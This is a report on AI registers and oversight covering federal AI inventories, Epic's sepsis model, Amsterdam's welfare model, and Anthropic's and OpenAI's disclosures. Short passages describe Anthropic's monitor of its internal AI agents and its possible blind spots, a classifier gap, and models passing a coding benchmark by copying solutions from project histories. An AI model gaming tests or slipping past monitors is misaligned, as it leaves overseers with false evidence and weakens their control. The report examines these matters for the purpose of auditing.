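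All four uses that the department flagged in 2024 are either no longer flagged or can't be found under the same name. One is a tool that helps the refugee office extract information about the parents of children separated at the border. The department says the tool only pulls key data from scanned notices, so its output isn't a principal basis for a decision.

That reasoning may hold if staff read the notices too. If they work only from the extracted data and the tool leaves out a parent's contact details, it's possible that no one will follow up. Extraction can then affect a family as much as an explicit recommendation would.

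Another of the four was a tool for sorting reports about the safety of children released from the office's care. In 2024 the department said the AI would recommend which reports to handle first. The 2025 list has a very similar tool with a different name, and its description doesn't mention priorities. The department may have dropped that function or described the same tool more narrowly. Matching entries by name, as Brookings did, would also miss a change like this.

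In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, encouraged a similar reading of the rule for hiring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM considers AI used to evaluate applicants generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. The official's own review then justifies the decision. OPM wanted to reassure agencies it considered overly cautious.

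The argument works if the review is really independent. The experiments with doctors give reason to doubt that, and so does the Department of Agriculture official who called a human in the loop "untenable". An agency that relies on this exception should first test whether its reviewers catch seeded errors, because otherwise it is skipping measurement of the AI on the basis of a human check it hasn't measured either.

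Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would close most of the loophole, but it would also cover many minor tools, and agencies might spend their limited time documenting software that polishes letters. A workable compromise would be to apply the wider test only to the presumed categories, such as benefits, health care, policing and hiring.

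### What inspectors found in September

FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration had listed no high-impact uses, and that its inspector general then found it had no process for identifying them. The inspector general's advisory, made public on 28 September 2026, also says the inventory omitted a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact. Managers disagreed, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. A certified pilot can be exempt from the minimum practices, but agencies still have to list it. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

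According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026), the tax inspector general examined five deployed high-impact uses in the Internal Revenue Service's inventory that help the service select its workload. Two had no documented impact assessment, and the assessments for the other three followed guidance older than M-25-21. The service promised to complete the assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. Without a waiver, it should have stopped the two unassessed uses in April.

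FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that IRS staff said they had checked the quality of the data, but only one of the five uses had documents describing the testing. Five uses are too few to estimate how often such documents are missing across the government.

The next inventory may be harder to compare with this one. On 29 September 2026 the president ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in most official communications. The legal definition stays the same for now, but the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a new one, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026). If Congress adopted a narrower definition, some older scoring tools could drop out of the inventory while agencies still used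 them.

### Have the records become a ritual?

Much of this probably fits a pattern that Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors often check an organisation's procedures for controlling its work instead of the work itself. Organisations then develop procedures that are easy to audit, which reassure people without showing them whether the work is any good. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), he added that officials use risk management to protect themselves from blame.

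Much of the federal record fits this argument. Eight of the nine safeguard questions can be answered from a list, and none requires evidence of how well the system performs. NASA said its high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed an unfinished review. At Homeland Security, some uses no longer had documentation after the label that required it was removed.

Other parts fit that explanation less well. Staff at the Internal Revenue Service say they did the data checks but didn't record them, which is nearly the opposite of an empty ritual. TSA gave one tool a stricter label, and Labor says it stopped uses that fell short. These agencies may still have been protecting their reputations, but even then the uses would have stopped.

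The 90 completed entries at Veterans Affairs would be the best place to test Power's argument. Inspectors could draw 20 entries at random, ask for the test reports, and have doctors check each system on recent cases. If most of the reports existed and matched the new results, the argument would look much weaker, at least for that department. No such study is known.

The best reply to Power is that publishing the inventory let outsiders see the changes. FedScoop and the Center for Democracy & Technology could compare January's list with July's and ask why answers had disappeared. If the register had been private, perhaps only the person who erased the answers would have known. Quinn Anex-Ries, another analyst at the Center, warned against treating the inventory as a "box-checking exercise", but also thought other agencies could learn from Homeland Security's decision to update its list during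 the year.

This reply is persuasive about erased fields and unexplained labels. It is weaker about completed fields, because outsiders can see that an agency answered "yes" but not whether the answer is true. Noticing a change also doesn't guarantee a remedy, and Homeland Security didn't respond to FedScoop's questions before the article appeared.

An organisation that can't publish its register can still keep every earlier version, give each entry a permanent ID, and require a reason for each change of status. An auditor should have access to all of it. If the welfare office relabelled its model "decision support", the auditor could find the old card and the six wrong refusals, and ask whether caseworkers had started reading the files.

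## Case reports from a hospital, a city and two AI developers

The Department of Veterans Affairs says in its inventory that it has tested its AI systems, but the inventory doesn't show how often they were wrong. A case report can include the error rate, who noticed the errors and what the organisation did about them.

### The sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients need antibiotics quickly. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that estimates each inpatient's risk of sepsis. Epic fitted the original version, a form of logistic regression, to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model used vital signs, laboratory results and doctors' orders, and updated its scores every 15 minutes. Staff could get an alert when a score reached the hospital's chosen threshold.

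Hundreds of American hospitals were using Epic's sepsis model before researchers outside the company published a large test of it. The hospitals did have Epic's documents, which gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Most hospitals would have had to enter the model in a register as "tested elsewhere, by the vendor".

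*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%), including 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis (33%). It would have missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

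Doctors had already started treating most of the 843. Only 183 of the patients the model flagged had sepsis and hadn't received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to look at 38 flagged patients to find one of these. That might be worthwhile if they examined all 38 carefully, but a nurse who has seen a run of false alarms may well dismiss the next alert.

Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model to the hospital, as a customer should before using it. A different threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but it couldn't have raised the AUC, because the AUC already takes every threshold into account.

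Epic's figure and Michigan's probably differ partly because they used different definitions of sepsis. Epic's definition relied partly on billing codes and on when doctors began treatment, while Wong's team used clinical criteria. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) examined this problem with about 77,000 stays at Michigan. With scores from the whole stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above others 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% with only the scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

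In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model. According to the health news site STAT, Epic changed its definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. That advice looks sensible, since Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that the original model's AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one network.

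The original alert may still have helped some patients. In a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) showed it to doctors and pharmacists for half of the patients. Those patients typically got antibiotics 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. An inaccurate alert can be useful if somebody follows it up quickly, so a hospital needs to measure both the alert's errors and its effect on treatment. By 2024, most American hospitals with predictive models said in a survey they had tested most of their models locally, but their answers don't establish how many had run a test as thorough as Michigan's.

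### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted a fairer way to choose which welfare applications to investigate for errors or fraud. Caseworkers had been making the choice, and many of their investigations found nothing wrong. The city built Smart Check, a model that scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier claims. The developers left out nationality, gender and age. The model couldn't reject an application, but flagged applicants might have to hand over bank statements or receive a home visit.

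MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). Before launch, the city knew much more about its model than most hospitals knew about the sepsis alert. It had trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, consulted outside experts and tested for bias. The first version wrongly flagged people with a non-Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. After the developers gave some past cases more weight in training, most of the difference disappeared on the test data.

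The city then tried the model on real applications for three months in 2023, and made any further use conditional on its accuracy and bias. The model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often than others. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers did, and was no better than them at finding the applications with real problems. The city dropped the model late that year, after spending roughly 500,000 euros.

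The correction may have failed because the training data covered only people whom someone had chosen to investigate. A model that treats groups equally among those people can still treat them unequally among all applicants. Chance may also have played a part, since a three-month pilot leaves few wrongly flagged people in each group. The city could stop without knowing which explanation was right, because its conditions were about how the model performed. It went back to letting caseworkers choose whom to investigate, so the problem that had led it to build Smart Check remained.

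Critics had argued that the city shouldn't run the pilot at all. Among them were the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart and the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients. People who apply for welfare can't easily refuse to take part, and a wrong flag brings an intrusive investigation when they already need money.

The city could have had the model score applications silently while caseworkers went on choosing whom to investigate. That would have shown how many people the model flagged and from which groups, but not whether it was right about applicants the caseworkers didn't investigate. To find that out, the city would have had to investigate at least a random sample of them, which also burdens people who have done nothing wrong. The argument for a live trial was therefore stronger here than for the invented welfare office, where caseworkers can check a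 refusal by rereading the file.

But some of the critics' objections had nothing to do with error rates. If a city shouldn't score poor people for suspicion, an accurate model is no more acceptable than an inaccurate one. A closure criterion can't settle whether the city should score them at all, and the city should decide that before anyone designs a pilot.

### Anthropic's index of its own research

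In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an estimate of the share of its AI research that AI now does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figures as a way to give the public and governments a view inside the company. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the estimate uses a scale by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works without a person). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February.

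Anthropic's own Claude models made these ratings of Claude's work, using Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic called the index a prototype. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also acknowledged that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. These disclosures give readers reason to be careful, but they don't include an error rate for the ratings.

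The headline figure of 26% at AL4 is sensitive to such errors. Anthropic put more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above and none at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. The line between close direction and supervision is easy to misjudge. If a tenth of the AL3 work belonged at AL4, the headline figure would rise to more than 32%. If a quarter of the AL4 work belonged at AL3, it would fall below 20%. Neither mistake would cancel out the rise since February, unless the ratings for the two months differed in some other way, such as a newer model making the later ones.

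Anthropic could check the ratings by having staff rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's answer. It has since advised other developers to validate AI graders against human experts and report statistical uncertainty, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

The September post also describes how Anthropic automatically monitors its AI agents. About 30,000 of them work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. In August the monitor blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. The monitor may block so few decisions because the agents rarely do anything wrong, or because it misses much of what they do wrong. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the share of deliberately planted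 bad actions that the monitor catches.

Outside evidence on the pace of research came in November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. After examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is consistent with a rising index but can't confirm the 26%, because a company can speed up for reasons other than AI, such as hiring.

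Readers can't check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other companies accelerate too.

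### Anthropic's roadmap and risk reports

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which together serve part of the purpose of a register. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers severe risks from its models, the reports assess the dangers and the evidence about them, and the roadmap lists goals for reducing them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the two are connected by Anthropic's commitment to pursue the relevant roadmap goals if a model reaches the policy's threshold for automating research.

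Each roadmap goal has a date and an area, such as security or alignment, but the public text names no owners. Anthropic gives an unredacted version to its employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. Some goals would be easy to verify. For example, by 1 January 2027 the company wants an internal method of attacking its own safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme find together. Other goals are vague, at least to outsiders, such as achieving "a strong majority" of an unpublished list of security improvements by July 2027.

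The roadmap's log, as of early June 2026, includes a 2 April entry recording two goals as achieved. Anthropic had launched some ambitious security research projects and completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. In May it postponed the first phase of the security projects from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the staff to work on the list of security improvements. It kept the old date visible and explained the change, which is good practice for any register.

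The data-retention goal shows how a company can meet a milestone while the underlying work is unfinished. Anthropic had promised that, within six weeks of the report, it would either publish a follow-up goal or announce that it wouldn't. On 5 May, within the deadline, it announced that it wouldn't. The company said it was working on a major data-retention project and that other internal processes would keep up the pressure. That may be true, but outsiders no longer have a date by which to check.

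Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. But the security improvements for which it delayed the other projects aren't due until July of that year.

Readers can follow one evidence gap over nine months in the Risk Reports. In its first report, from February 2026, Anthropic assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks, including through automated research. METR (2026) judged in May that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, which METR thought revealed little because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

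Anthropic was expected to revise the report, so METR also reviewed the anticipated version. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR kept these criticisms and noted that the report didn't apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

The second report came out on 14 August and ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and that its clearest tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic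 risk had been low, but thought the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The gap was therefore still open, and the tests that no longer registered improvements had become less useful as evidence.

A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes how Anthropic was late to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests. The company disclosed the gap and revised its earlier rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Organisations should reopen old entries in this way, but regular seeded requests could have revealed the gap in days.

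Anthropic also changed the threshold for novel weapons. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who want to build them, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to the August report, the company's models may significantly help people who want to build such weapons but don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may be a better guide to when extra protection is necessary, but a reader who saw only "threshold not met" in two successive reports could miss the change.

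thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary, counts the disclosures in the company's favour, partly because Anthropic didn't have to make them. This is a fair point. A developer that published nothing would give METR and the press less to criticise, and readers shouldn't conclude that it had fewer gaps.

Outside checks on AI developers are growing but remain limited. In October Anthropic gave employee-level access to a six-person team from METR, which Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs considers too small to audit such a company, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic also chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint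 business group with Accenture. An auditor with that much other business at stake may find it hard to publish unfavourable findings.

### OpenAI's benchmark audit

In February 2026 OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, partly because models had seen some of its problems in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. In July the company withdrew that recommendation after estimating from an audit that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken.

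In each task, a model has to add a feature to existing software, and automated tests accept or reject the result. These tests are ordinary programs, so a pass or fail isn't an AI judgement. But organisations use the scores to decide which models to trust, and OpenAI uses such results in decisions about deployment and safety.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in the public set as suspicious. AI agents examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the public set). Separately, five software engineers reviewed every flagged task, forming a view before they read the AI's analysis, and identified 249 as broken (34.1%).

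Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so both counts leave out any faults the filter missed. OpenAI could have had engineers check 100 of those tasks at random. If they had found no faults, the upper bound on the fault rate would have been 3% by the rule of three, or about 13 more broken tasks.

Some faults make models look worse than they are. For example, a test may reject a working program because it lacks a function name that the instructions never mentioned. Other tests are too lenient and accept unfinished work. The best reported pass rate was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests, lucky guesses or copying may explain some of these passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks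 AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

The tasks were presumably just as broken when OpenAI recommended them, so the original evidence was weaker than it looked. The faults mattered more as models improved. When the best pass rate was 23.3%, models failed about 561 tasks, at least 312 of which were sound. At 80.3%, only 144 failures remained, and all of them could have been on broken tasks, so the benchmark could no longer show whether a better model was possible. Evidence can therefore expire when systems improve, even if the test stays the same.

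An organisation that relied on the benchmark can still conclude that coding models have improved a lot, provided that copying doesn't explain the increase. The pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if all the passes at the start were on sound tasks, and as many as possible at the end were on broken ones, the pass rate on sound tasks would have risen from 35% to 70%.

Any claim that one model is better than another by five points should be reopened, because five points is only 37 tasks. Any claim that a model is too weak at coding to be dangerous should be reopened too, because overly strict tests can hide what it can do. Purchasing decisions and public rankings may also need review. For instance, the Center for AI Safety had moved its public dashboard to the benchmark, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

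To find such claims quickly, an organisation has to record which benchmark and version each register entry relies on. It can then search for "SWE-Bench Pro" and mark the evidence in every matching entry as expired. Without that record, someone has to remember which decisions the score influenced.

### What four selected cases can prove

| | Sepsis alert | Smart Check | Anthropic's index | Coding benchmark |
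|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it judged | Which inpatients might have sepsis | Which welfare applications to investigate | How much research Claude leads | Whether a model had solved a coding task |
| Evidence at launch | The vendor's tests at other hospitals | Accuracy and bias tests on past cases | AI ratings, with a warning about them | A design meant to improve on an older benchmark |
| Who exposed the gap | Researchers at a hospital that used Epic | The city, through its pilot | Anthropic, when it published the index | OpenAI, which had recommended the benchmark |
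| What followed | A new version and advice to train it locally | The city dropped the model | Plans for outside evaluators | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation |

These cases are well known because somebody ran a test or disclosed a weakness and published the result. A hospital that never checked its alert wouldn't appear in the table, and neither would a city that tested a model, found it accurate and kept it without publishing the result. The four cases are therefore no guide to how common bad AI judgements are, or how often organisations act when they find one. All four also involved people with unusual skills or budgets, and a small welfare office might not have been able to run any of these tests.

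A single case can still disprove a general rule. The sepsis study shows that a model used in hundreds of hospitals may not work well in each of them. Smart Check shows that a model can still be biased in use after its bias on past cases has been removed.

None of the cases can show that a register would have helped. A hospital with a card for the sepsis alert would have recorded it as "tested elsewhere" years before 2021. Its managers might then have ordered a local test, or read Epic's figure of 0.76 to 0.83 and decided it was good enough.
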